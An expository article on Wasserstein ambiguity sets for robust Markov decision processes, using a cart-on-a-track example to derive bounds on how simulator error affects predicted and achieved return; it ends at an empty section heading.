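# Wasserstein ambiguity sets for robust Markov decision processes: bounding the error between a simulator and the real dynamics

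## Markov decision processes, simulators and the Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains all probability distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of how programs learn to act from rewards) use these sets to plan with a simulator they know is imperfect. For each situation and action, the simulator predicts a distribution over what happens next. The planner assumes that the real distribution lies within a given distance of that prediction, and looks for the course of action that does best under the worst distribution allowed. If the assumption holds, the plan guarantees a minimum level of performance in the real system. The plan is cautious because it also guards against many distributions that will never occur.

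### The decision problem

Take a cart on a straight track two metres long, with a motor that shifts it by up to ten centimetres at a time. Its operator wants it at the centre mark. The state s is the cart's position in metres, anywhere from −1 to 1, and the action a is the shift that the controller commands, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. A transition kernel P gives, for each state and action, the probability distribution P(·|s,a) of the next state s′. In the simulator the motor delivers exactly the commanded shift, so the simulator kernel P̂ puts all its probability on the single point s + a. On the real track a slight slope carries the cart one centimetre too far to the right, so the real kernel P* puts all its probability on s + a + 0.01. Neither distribution depends on how the cart came to be at s, which is what the word "Markov" stands for. (A cart that rolled on after each push would need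 its velocity in the state as well.)

A Markov decision process adds a reward and a discount to these ingredients. The reward here is r(s,a) = −|s|, a penalty equal to the distance from the mark. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now, and the discounted return of a run is the sum

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) distinguishes stationary policies, which use only the current state, from history-dependent policies, which may use everything observed so far. The difference matters once the kernel is uncertain. The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted return of policy π starting from state s.

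Let γ be 0.9, and let the policy move the cart towards the mark as fast as the motor allows. A simulated cart that starts at 0.3 then visits 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and stays at 0 from there on, for a return of −(0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.1) = −0.561. The Bellman equation reaches the same number one step at a time. It equates the value of a state with the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state:

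V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ E[V^π(s′)], where s′ follows P(·|s, π(s)).

So V(0.1) = −0.1, V(0.2) = −0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.29, and V(0.3) = −0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.29) = −0.561. To find the best policy, a planner takes the maximum over actions on the right-hand side. For finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément proves that the resulting equation has exactly one solution and that some stationary, deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Applying the right-hand side to a guess for V shrinks its largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the planner can start from any guess and repeat until the error is small enough.

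There is another way to do the same sum, and the theory of simulator error needs it. Instead of following the cart through time, count how much of its discounted time it spends at each place. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, call this the policy's occupancy measure and describe it as a footprint:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

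The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. The cart that starts at 0.3 has weight 0.1 there, 0.09 at 0.2, 0.081 at 0.1 and the remaining 0.729 at the mark. Its average reward under these weights is −0.0561, and dividing by 1 − γ gives back −0.561.

### How far apart are two predictions?

The cart simulator is off by a centimetre everywhere. A planner needs a measure of error that assigns a small value to this discrepancy.

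The Wasserstein distance W1 supplies one. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the customary picture: one distribution is a pile of sand, the other is the pile that it has to become, and the cost of the work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. W1 is the cost of the cheapest way to do it. More exactly, a coupling of two distributions μ and ν is a joint distribution of a pair (x, y) in which x alone follows μ and y alone follows ν. It specifies how much mass goes from each x to each y, and it may split the mass at one point among several destinations. Then

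W1(μ, ν) = the smallest value of E[d(x, y)] over all couplings of μ and ν,

where d, the ground metric, is the distance between individual states. Suppose the simulator puts the cart at 0.2 for certain, while the real cart stops at 0.2 half the time and at 0.24 the other half. Half the mass has to travel four centimetres, so W1 is 0.02.

A second formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual, gives the same number from the other side. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input, so a 1-Lipschitz function of position never changes by more than a centimetre per centimetre. The dual form is

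W1(μ, ν) = the largest value of E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

Any coupling gives an upper bound on W1, and any 1-Lipschitz function f gives a lower bound. For point masses at 0 and 0.01, the only coupling moves all the mass by 0.01, and f(x) = −x gives a difference in expectation of 0.01, so W1 is exactly 0.01. W1 suits this subject because of its dual form. If a value function has Lipschitz constant L_V in the state, then replacing one next-state distribution with another changes its expectation by at most L_V times the W1 distance between them.

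Two older measures of difference behave quite otherwise on the same pair of points. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The event "the cart is at exactly 0" has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so the total variation is 1, the most it can ever be. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is infinite as soon as the first distribution puts mass where the second has none. Zhu and colleagues use two point masses to make the contrast between the divergence and W1. Random noise in the cart's motion softens it without removing it:

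| Two next-state distributions | W1 | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points at 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | infinite |
| Points at 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Normal around 0 and 0.01, standard deviation 0.001 | 0.01 | just under 1 | 50 |
| Normal around 0 and 0.01, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, total variation and the divergence are the same for a simulator that misses by a centimetre as for one that misses by half the track. Only W1 shows that the first is nearly right. With noise, the other two measures vary with the size of the error relative to the noise, so a very precise machine looks worse than a less precise one with the same offset.

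So when a simulator is deterministic, the set of all distributions whose divergence from its point prediction is below some finite limit contains only the prediction itself. A total-variation limit of 0.1 admits other distributions, but each must put at least 0.9 of its mass on exactly the predicted point. The real cart's next-state distribution is in neither of these sets, but it is in the W1 set of radius 0.01.

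W1 is only as sensible as its ground metric, and Zhu and colleagues stress that choosing this metric is part of the modelling. If the cart's state includes velocity, the modeller has to decide how many metres per second count as much as one metre. The ball's radius also has units, so a radius of 0.01 in metres is 1 in centimetres. For a machine whose states are "working", "under repair" and "scrapped", there may be no natural distance. Setting the distance between any two different states to 1 turns W1 into total variation, so it no longer has an advantage over total variation.

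Some papers use the p-Wasserstein distance, W_p, which averages the p-th power of the distance moved and then takes the p-th root. A larger p gives long moves more weight. For example, one cart might always stop a centimetre from where the simulator predicts, while another stops in the right place 99 times in 100 and a metre away otherwise. Both are at W1 distance 0.01 metres from the simulator, the second because 1% of the mass moves one metre. In W2, the first is still at 0.01 but the second is at 0.1. A W1 ball therefore protects against rare large errors as well as constant small ones, and whether that is useful depends on which kind of error the simulator makes.

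### The ball and the worst case

For a radius ε, the ball around the simulator's prediction at (s,a) is the set of all distributions p with

W1(p, P̂(·|s,a)) ≤ ε.

The ambiguity set for the whole system consists of every kernel whose distribution at each state and action lies in the ball for that state and action. Zhu and colleagues give this as the canonical formulation. *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (Neufeld and Sester, 2023) also uses it, for states that form a closed subset of d-dimensional Euclidean space and a Wasserstein distance of any whole-number order.

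The robust value of a policy is its expected discounted return under the worst kernel in the set:

V_ε^π(s) = the smallest value of V^π(s) over all kernels P in the ambiguity set.

If the real kernel P* belongs to the set, the real return cannot fall below the robust value, because the robust value is the minimum return over all kernels in the set. The hard parts are computing this minimum, keeping it high enough to be useful, and knowing that P* is in the set.

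One step of the cart illustrates the minimum. The cart is at 0.1, the controller commands −0.1, and the task ends once the cart has collected the reward at its next position. Under the simulator's dynamics, the return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1. With ε = 0.01, the average of |s′| is at most 0.01 by the dual form, because |s′| is 1-Lipschitz and equals 0 at the predicted point. The robust value is therefore −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.109. At least two distributions in the ball attain this value. One puts the cart a centimetre off every time, and the other sends it to the end of the track once in a hundred tries. A steeper penalty near the end of the track would make the second worse than the first.

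Zhu and colleagues describe a 2019 Wasserstein method by Abdullah and others that limits the average squared W2 distance over the states and actions that the policy visits, instead of setting a limit at each state and action. A kernel may then be very wrong at one state and action if it is nearly right at the others, so a bound for each state and action no longer applies.

### Rectangularity

The worst kernel can be thought of as the choice of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics. Because each state and action has its own ball, the adversary can choose there regardless of what it chose elsewhere. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming* (journal version 2005), calls this rectangularity and describes it as a form of independence, in which a choice at one state and action does not limit later choices. The name fits because a rectangle is the set of points whose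 coordinates each range freely over an interval. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* distinguishes two kinds. An (s,a)-rectangular set lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, whereas an s-rectangular set lets it choose separately for every state but may link its choices for different actions within a state. A set built from a separate Wasserstein ball around each P̂(·|s,a) is (s,a)-rectangular.

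The real cart's one defect is a slope that pushes it to the right wherever it stands. The rectangular adversary may push the cart away from the mark on either side, which a slope that always pushes right cannot do. This makes the guarantee too pessimistic, sometimes severely.

The reason to accept rectangularity is that robust problems are harder to solve without it. In a small example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions in a starting state leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. Both states lead back to the start. The planner does not know which action is the good one, but it is the same one every time. The best stationary policy tosses a coin at each visit and has a worst-case return of ½γ/(1 − γ²), which is 2.37 for γ = 0.9. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, observes which state follows, and plays the right action from then on,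 for a return of γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)), or 4.29. So the best policy must remember the past, even though only two kernels are possible. For general sets, even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently on all instances. An (s,a)-rectangular set for the same example would have to include a kernel in which both actions lead to the bad state, which would reduce the robust value to zero. In exchange, a version of the Bellman equation with a minimum inside it holds again.

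In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020), the adversary can choose a different kernel from the set at every step, whereas a real cart has a single fixed kernel that nobody knows. Iyengar calls these the dynamic and the static model, and shows that they give the same worst-case value for any stationary policy, because the dynamic adversary's best response to a policy that never changes is to choose the same kernel at every step. Planning with the dynamic model, which gives the adversary more freedom, therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee for a stationary policy. The two values can differ only for policies that learn during operation, such as the one with the coin.

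### Three different things in a ball

Papers on "Wasserstein robust" decision processes differ in which object they put in the ball, and results for one version do not apply to another without some work.

The version of the ball defined above is centred on the distribution of the next state. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) uses this version, with a separate set of possible next-state distributions for each state and action. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) also uses it and centres the ball on the training environment. This version is the natural choice for a simulator because a simulator produces only next states.

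Control engineers often trust their equations of motion and doubt only the noise. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, writes the next state as a known function f(s, a, w) of the state, the action and a random disturbance w, and puts the ball around the distribution of w. The ball is centred on the empirical distribution of N recorded disturbances, with weight 1/N on each. If f changes by at most L units per unit of w, then a disturbance ball of radius ε produces next-state distributions within Lε of the simulated one, because any plan for moving the disturbances also moves the next states, at most L times as far. For the cart, with s′ = s + a + w, L is 1 and the two balls coincide away from the ends of the track. In general, the disturbance ball is the smaller set. For example, if the cart also has a velocity and the noise acts only on that velocity,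 every model in the disturbance ball gives the same position after one step. The guarantee then doesn't cover an error in the position equation, however large the radius, whereas a next-state ball would include such an error.

The remaining version puts the Wasserstein ball around a distribution over kernels. For example, if each cart in a fleet runs on its own slope, each has its own kernel, and the fleet gives a distribution over kernels. Yang (2017), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes With Wasserstein Distance*, treats the vector of all transition probabilities and rewards at each state as random and puts a Wasserstein ball around its distribution. Derman and Mannor also put a ball around distributions over transition vectors, as do Grand-Clément and Kroer (2020) in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*.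 The extra level adds less than it seems to because, as Grand-Clément and Kroer point out, the Bellman equation depends on the distribution only through its mean, so the adversary in effect chooses an average transition vector. When the centre is a single kernel, the ball reduces to an ordinary set of transition vectors close to the given one.

The ground metric is now a distance between lists of probabilities, and the usual choices are plain norms. Suppose the cart's track is divided into one-centimetre cells and the simulator puts the cart in cell 100. The Euclidean distance between the simulator's list and the real one is √2 whether the real cart lands in cell 101 or cell 150. A Wasserstein ball built on such a norm therefore ignores how far apart the states are, which W1 took into account in the point-mass comparison, unless somebody deliberately builds the distance between states into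 the norm.

Yang's 2017 test case uses such a norm. The task is to run an air conditioner for twelve five-minute stages. The states are 21 indoor temperatures, the actions are on and off, and the uncertainty comes from the occupants. The ordinary optimal policy had a worst-case reward 21% below that of the robust policy. Because the robust policy maximises the worst case by construction, the only new information is the size of the gap. At a fixed radius, the ball shrinks as the order p increases, although Yang remarks that it grows. For example, the cart that goes astray once in a hundred tries is inside the W1 ball of radius 0.01 but outside the W2 ball of the same radius.

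### From uncertain matrices to Wasserstein balls

Planning against the worst kernel in a set dates back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973. They confined the transition matrix to a polytope, a region with flat faces, but according to Iyengar they did not discuss how to construct one. Little came of the idea for three decades. Interest revived with the observation, which Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) make in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that optimal solutions may depend very strongly on transition probabilities that people can often estimate only poorly. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), they had described the uncertainty by limits on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and found an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion, so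 by their account robustness adds practically no computation.

Iyengar independently arrived at much the same sets and developed the theory of when the recursion is correct. Rectangularity came from Epstein and Schneider's work in economics on decision makers with several priors. Iyengar argued that Nilim and El Ghaoui had written down a robust recursion without showing that its solution equals the robust value, and that the two are equal only under rectangularity. Both groups were concerned with statistical error. They assumed a table of observed transitions between finitely many states and took the set from the confidence region around the observed frequencies. The divergence is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but a poor one for a simulator with continuous states and little noise, for the reasons in the table above.

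Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) continued this statistical approach in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They use an observation history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then look for the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. They are also associated with s-rectangular sets and with the proof that general sets can require policies with memory.

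A separate line of work began from the complaint that planning for worst-case kernels produces overly conservative policies. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) let the planner use partial knowledge of how likely different parameters are, expressed as nested sets, each with a confidence level. This made the uncertain object a distribution over parameters. Yang's 2017 letter kept that object when it introduced the Wasserstein distance, so the earliest Wasserstein version places its ball around a distribution over parameters, which now looks odd. Yang's 2018 paper moved the ball to the distribution of the disturbance, and reinforcement learning work from about 2019 moved it to the distribution of the next state, where the distance between a simulated cart and a real one is a distance along the track.

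## Theorems on how simulator error becomes an error in predicted return

Starting at 0.3 and moving towards the mark at full speed, the simulated cart had a return of −0.561. On the real track, the slope slows the same cart, which passes through 0.21, 0.12 and 0.03. It then stays at 0.01, because the slope cancels each command of −0.01. Its return is −0.674, so an error of one centimetre per step changes the return by 0.113. A value-error bound limits this gap for any system whose simulator is within ε of the real kernel.

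### From one step to the whole return

Fix a policy. Let V be its value function in the real system and V̂ its value function in the simulator, with the same reward in both. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the reward and leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ ( E*[V(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)] ),

where E* averages over the real next state and Ê over the simulated one. The two terms differ both in the distribution and in the function. Adding and subtracting E*[V̂(s′)] separates the two differences:

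V(s) − V̂(s) = γ ( E*[V̂(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)] ) + γ E*[ V(s′) − V̂(s′) ].

The first bracket compares one function under two distributions. By the dual form of W1 it is at most L_V ε, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V̂. The last term is the original gap again, one step later and multiplied by γ. Substituting the equation into itself therefore adds at most γL_V ε for the first step, γ²L_V ε for the second, and so on:

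|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γL_V ε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γL_V ε/(1 − γ).

If the simulator's reward is also wrong, by at most η, the same argument adds η/(1 − γ).

The proof could instead add and subtract Ê[V(s′)], which would replace the Lipschitz constant of the simulated value function with that of the real one. The bound therefore holds with the smaller of the two constants, although a planner can usually compute only the simulator's.

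*Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its model of the world, gives the bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps and calls the Lipschitz assumption indispensable. Without it, the value function could jump, so a small error in position could cause a large error in value. For example, if the track ended at a sheer drop one centimetre past the predicted stopping point, a one-centimetre error could eliminate the entire remaining return.

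### How steep the value function can be

The L_V in this bound follows from two constants that describe the problem. L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the state. L_P limits how fast the next-state distribution changes with the state, so taking the same action in two states a distance d apart gives next-state distributions at most L_P d apart in W1.

Start the Bellman recursion for the optimal value function from the guess V = 0, which has Lipschitz constant 0. If the current guess has constant L, then the average of that guess over the next state has constant at most L_P L, so for each action the updated value has constant at most L_r + γL_P L. Taking the maximum over actions cannot raise this, because the maximum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them. After many rounds,

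L_V ≤ L_r (1 + γL_P + (γL_P)² + …) = L_r/(1 − γL_P).

The series converges only if γL_P is less than 1. The distance between two nearby starting states may grow by a factor of L_P at every step, while the discount multiplies the weight of each step by γ. If the product is below 1, a small difference at the start has a limited effect on the return. Otherwise the derivation gives no finite constant, and *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) contains a single-action process whose value function is not Lipschitz even though its reward and kernel are. In a task with finitely many steps, the sum is finite whatever L_P is, but it may be very large.

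Putting the two results together gives a bound in terms of the problem's own constants:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γL_r ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)).

If γ = 0.95, L_r = 1, L_P = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, then γL_P = 0.855, L_V is at most 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9, and the bound is 0.95 × 6.9 × 0.01/0.05 ≈ 1.3. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, returns lie between −20 and 0, so the error is at most about 7% of that range. This bound is usable, though it is 131 times the single-step error ε.

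For a fixed policy the derivation needs more care, because two carts in different places usually receive different commands. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) accounts for this with the policy's own Lipschitz constant L_π, which gives the kernel under the policy a constant of L_P(1 + L_π). This bound can be very loose. The cart's policy has L_π = 1, since near the mark a cart one centimetre further out receives a command one centimetre larger. The formula therefore gives a constant of 2, and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is well above 1. But the larger command brings the two carts together, and the true constant is 1. The optimal-value argument avoids the problem here because the full-speed policy is optimal in the simulator. Its simulated value function is therefore the optimal one, and L_V is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

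Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same bound by another route, which shows how errors compound. Run the simulator and the real system forward under the same sequence of actions, and let δₙ be the W1 distance between their distributions after n steps. Passing both distributions through one kernel stretches the distance between them by at most that kernel's Lipschitz constant K. Replacing the kernel by the other one for one of the two adds at most ε. Hence

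δₙ ≤ K δₙ₋₁ + ε, and so δₙ ≤ ε (1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Either kernel can be the shared one, so K is the smaller of the two constants. The expected reward n steps ahead is wrong by at most L_r δₙ, and summing the discounted errors gives the formula above with K in place of L_P. Asadi and colleagues prove this for a process with one action and a reward that depends only on the state, without requiring bounded rewards. They also show that the bound is exact for linear deterministic dynamics with a linear reward.

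With γ = 0.95, L_r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the constant matters as follows:

| Lipschitz constant of the kernel | Bound on prediction error after 50 steps | Bound on L_V | Bound on error in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 400 | 76 |

When the Lipschitz constant is below 1, the effect of old errors fades and the prediction error levels off. At 1, the prediction error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and above 1 it grows exponentially. A modeller can benefit from the smaller constant by building a smooth simulator, provided it stays within ε of the real kernel.

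### Only visited states count

So far ε has been the largest error anywhere, including at states the policy never reaches. Keeping the exact one-step error, instead of replacing it by L_V ε, removes this waste. *Dual-Frontier* derives the result by repeating the substitution n times and noting that the remainder shrinks like γⁿ when rewards are bounded. For a policy started at s₀,

V(s₀) − V̂(s₀) = γ/(1 − γ) × E_ρ[ E*[V̂(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)] ],

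where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure in the real system. This is an equality. The dual form turns it into a bound:

|V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)| ≤ γL_V/(1 − γ) × E_ρ[ W1(P*(·|s,a), P̂(·|s,a)) ].

The bound now uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits, rather than the largest error over all states and actions. If the simulator is badly wrong at a place where the policy spends 2% of its discounted time, that error adds only 2% of its size to the average.

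We can check the equality by hand for the cart. Its real positions are 0.3, 0.21, 0.12 and then points close to the mark, with weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and a combined 0.729. At the first position the simulator predicts 0.2 but the cart arrives at 0.21, where V̂ is lower by 0.0271. The drop in V̂ is 0.019 at the second position and 0.01 at each later one. The weighted average is 0.01252, and multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) = 9 gives 0.113, the gap found at the start. The uniform bound with L_V = 10 gives 0.9, about eight times too large, because it uses the steepest possible slope of the value function everywhere, while the cart spends most of its discounted time near the mark, where V̂ changes by only one unit per metre.

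The formula can take either its occupancy measure or its value function from the simulator, but not both. The choice depends on the term added and subtracted in the derivation. If that term contains V̂, the occupancy measure comes from the real system, which the planner has not yet visited. If it contains V, the occupancy measure comes from the simulator, so the planner can compute it, but the bound then needs the Lipschitz constant of the real value function.

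*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the weighted bound in a guarantee for simulators learned from data. Its corollary assumes that the *expected next value* is Lipschitz in the current state, but its proof uses a Lipschitz value function. A simulator that sends every state to the same distribution has a constant expected next value, so the corollary as stated would imply that the simulator's error is zero, however wrong that distribution is. The argument is sound if the value function is assumed to be Lipschitz instead.

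The weighted form suits a policy that is already fixed. When a planner is still comparing policies, each policy has its own occupancy measure, and the planner may favour a policy that visits the states where the simulator is too optimistic. Theorems about optimal policies therefore use the largest error over all states and actions instead.

### Deploying the simulator's best policy

Let V* be the highest value that any policy reaches in the real system, and V̂* the highest in the simulator. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) bounds both the difference between V* and V̂* and the loss from using the simulator's optimal policy in the real system. The results are stated for minimising costs, but they carry over to rewards with a change of sign. The basic assumptions are a bounded, continuous reward, a compact action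 set, and transition kernels that are continuous in state and action.

Instead of starting from W1, they measure the kernel error along one function f:

d_f(P*, P̂) = the largest value over all s and a of | E*[f(s′)] − Ê[f(s′)] |.

By the dual form, d_f is at most the Lipschitz constant of f times the largest W1 distance. It can be far smaller, because W1 takes the worst case over every 1-Lipschitz function, while only one function affects the return. Suppose the real cart lands a centimetre to the left or right of the predicted point with equal probability. The W1 distance is then 0.01 everywhere. But V̂ is piecewise linear, so if the predicted point is 0.25, in the middle of a linear piece, the two errors cancel exactly. Away from the ends of the track, the largest discrepancy is 0.01, at the mark, where V̂ has its sharpest corner, whereas the product L_V ε is 0.1. An error in a part of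 the state that does not affect the value, such as the colour of the cart, also adds to W1 but leaves d_f at zero.

Theorem 2.4 of Zhou and colleagues is the value-error bound for optimal values. With η again the largest reward error,

|V*(s) − V̂*(s)| ≤ ( η + γ d_{V*}(P*, P̂) )/(1 − γ).

The proof adds and subtracts a term as before. Taking the maximum over actions does not increase the error bound, because two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between the quantities being maximised. If V* is Lipschitz, L_V ε can replace d_{V*}.

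This does not yet settle how well the simulator's optimal policy π̂ performs in reality. Its loss has two parts:

V* − V^π̂ = (V* − V̂*) + (V̂* − V^π̂).

The first part is the difference between optimal values. The second is the gap between the simulated and real returns of one fixed policy. Each part is at most (η + γ d_{V̂*})/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most twice that. Theorem 2.7 states this bound and two others, which differ in the value function they use:

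| Value function along which the kernel error is measured | Bound on the loss when the reward is exact |
|---|---|
| simulated, V̂* | 2γ d_{V̂*}/(1 − γ) |
| both | γ (d_{V*} + d_{V̂*})/(1 − γ) |
| real, V* | 2γ d_{V*}/(1 − γ)² |

In the numerical example, if both systems have the same Lipschitz constants, the first two rows bound the loss by 2.6. The last row bounds it by 52, which is more than the whole range of returns. The extra factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because the second part of the loss involves V̂*. Replacing V̂* with V* there introduces their difference, which already contains one such factor.

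The first row is usually the most useful for a given simulator, since solving the simulator produces V̂*. It also applies when the simulator is smooth but the real system's value function is not Lipschitz. The last row is useful for statistical analysis of a simulator fitted to data. V* is fixed, while V̂* depends on the same data as the kernel error, so a bound that uses V* can give faster sampling rates. None of the three bounds requires a continuous policy. The simulated value of π̂ is V̂*, whose Lipschitz constant comes from the optimal-value recursion, so π̂ may switch abruptly between full left and full right.

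A bound proportional to ε may still be too pessimistic. Zhou and colleagues cite a result by Mania, Tu and Recht for linear dynamics with quadratic costs, where the loss shrinks with the square of the model error once the model is close enough.

### Earlier results and unbounded costs

Much of this predates the work of Zhou and colleagues, who credit the bound on L_V to Hinderer (2005). They acknowledge that their two theorems for discounted returns had already appeared in Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, with their Theorem 2.7 as a refinement. They say that the 2024 work independently recovered and extended results by Gordienko and Salem (1998), which include a weighted form of the bound in the last row of the table. Work on approximating decision processes in general goes back at least to Fox (1971), and Müller (1997) set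 up the comparison of kernels through classes of test functions.

Bozkurt and colleagues extend the analysis to costs without an upper limit. In a linear system with quadratic costs, V* and the value of the deployed policy are both quadratic functions of the state, so their difference usually grows without limit and has no finite bound. They divide this difference by a weight w(s) ≥ 1 that grows with the state. They also require that, under a few relevant policies, the expected weight of the next state is at most κ times the current weight, with γκ < 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) then becomes 1/(1 − γκ), and the bound allows a larger loss at states with larger weights. A quadratic function also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so in the quadratic example they directly compare one Bellman update in each model instead of using W1.

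A simulator whose reward is always one unit too high has η = 1, yet it ranks all policies correctly. Comparing its reward with a shifted and rescaled version of the real reward removes this error's contribution to the bound without changing which policy is best.

Their W1 bound applies directly to simulators that leave out noise. If the real next state is f(s,a) + N, with N a random disturbance of mean zero, and the simulator predicts f(s,a), then the W1 distance is exactly E‖N‖, the average size of N, because a point mass has only one coupling with any other distribution. The loss from planning without noise is at most 2γL_V E‖N‖/(1 − γκ). With κ = 1 and an average disturbance of one centimetre, the bound in the numerical example is again 2.6.

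### Long-run average reward

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the average reward per step. The discounted bounds seem useless here because 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. But the return grows at the same rate. Multiplying Theorem 2.4 by 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1 turns discounted values into averages per step, and the optimal averages of the two systems differ by at most

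η + Lε,

where L limits the Lipschitz constants of the discounted value functions for all γ close to 1. Zhou and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2.6 for compact state spaces. Their Theorem 2.9 bounds the loss from deploying the simulator's optimal policy by 2η + 2Lε. The bound with (1 − γ)² in the denominator would not survive the limit, which is one reason for having the others.

If L_P is below 1 for both kernels, L can be L_r/(1 − L_P). With L_r = 1, L_P = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the optimal averages differ by at most 0.1 per step, and the loss from deployment is at most 0.2 per step. The condition L_P < 1 is stricter than γL_P < 1, and the cart fails it because its L_P is 1. However, L = 12 still works for the cart. Even against the slope, the cart reaches the mark within 12 steps from anywhere on the track, so a centimetre's difference at the start changes the total penalty by at most 12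 centimetres.

The same paper offers a second approach, which assumes a condition called minorisation. Under this condition, from every state and under every action, the next state comes with probability at least p from one common distribution. A machine that occasionally resets itself has this property. Each reset erases the effect of the past, so p plays the role that 1 − γ played in the discounted case. Theorem 2.5 bounds the difference between optimal averages, and Theorem 2.8 bounds the loss from deployment. Both bounds use d_h, where h is the relative value function, which records how much better it is to start in one state than in another. One version of Theorem 2.8 contains a factor 2/p, which is large when resets are rare. The other avoids this factor by using the relative value functions of both systems. The deterministic cart never resets, so only the first approach covers it.

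### The gap between the robust value and the real optimum

How much return can a planner give up by guarding against the whole ball? Let V_ε* be the highest robust value that any policy achieves. Theorem 3.1 of *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* answers with

0 ≤ V*(s) − V_ε*(s) ≤ 2(1 + γ) L_r ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)).

(The paper writes the right-hand side as a double sum, which equals this expression.) The main assumption is that the real kernel lies in the ball at every state and action. The real kernel must also be Lipschitz in state and action with γL_P < 1, the action set must be compact, and the simulator kernel must vary continuously. The reward may depend on the current state, action and next state, and must be Lipschitz in all three. It must also be bounded if the ball is W1 and the state space is unbounded. The theorem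 allows unbounded rewards with higher-order balls, but then the simulator kernel must be Lipschitz and the discount factor must satisfy a stricter limit.

An earlier theorem by Neufeld, Sester and Šikić guarantees that some kernel in the ball is a worst case for the whole problem, so V_ε* is the ordinary optimal value under that kernel. The proof then only has to compare the optimal values of two fixed kernels, which it does by the same adding and subtracting as before.

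That comparison explains the constants. The worst-case kernel and the real kernel each lie within ε of the simulator, possibly in opposite directions, so they can be up to 2ε apart. If the simulator is exact, the real kernel is the centre of the ball, the worst-case kernel is at most ε away from it, and the factor 2 disappears. The earlier bound's factor γ becomes 1 + γ because the reward may now depend on the next state, so an error in the next state changes both the immediate reward and the value that follows.

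In the numerical example, the theorem bounds the gap by 5.4, or by 2.7 if the simulator is exact. If rewards depend only on the present state and action, the same proof gives γ in place of 1 + γ, and the gap is at most 2.6. The robust policy's real loss is then also at most 2.6, because its real return is at least its robust value. The bound for the policy planned on the simulator alone was also 2.6, so switching to the robust policy does not improve the worst-case guarantee on loss.

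The bound is linear in ε because the radius enters only through the dual form, which multiplies it by a Lipschitz constant, and the later steps only add such terms with fixed weights. The dimension of the state space does not appear in the bound because the dual form depends on the states only through the distances between them. Neufeld and Sester stress both properties. Dimension can still affect the bound through its constants. A simulator that misses by one centimetre in each of 100 coordinates is ten centimetres off in Euclidean distance, so for a fixed error per coordinate, the radius needed to contain the real kernel grows with the square root of the dimension. The number of samples needed to estimate a distribution to within a given W1 distance can grow much faster with dimension.

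## Theorems on planning against the worst model in the ball

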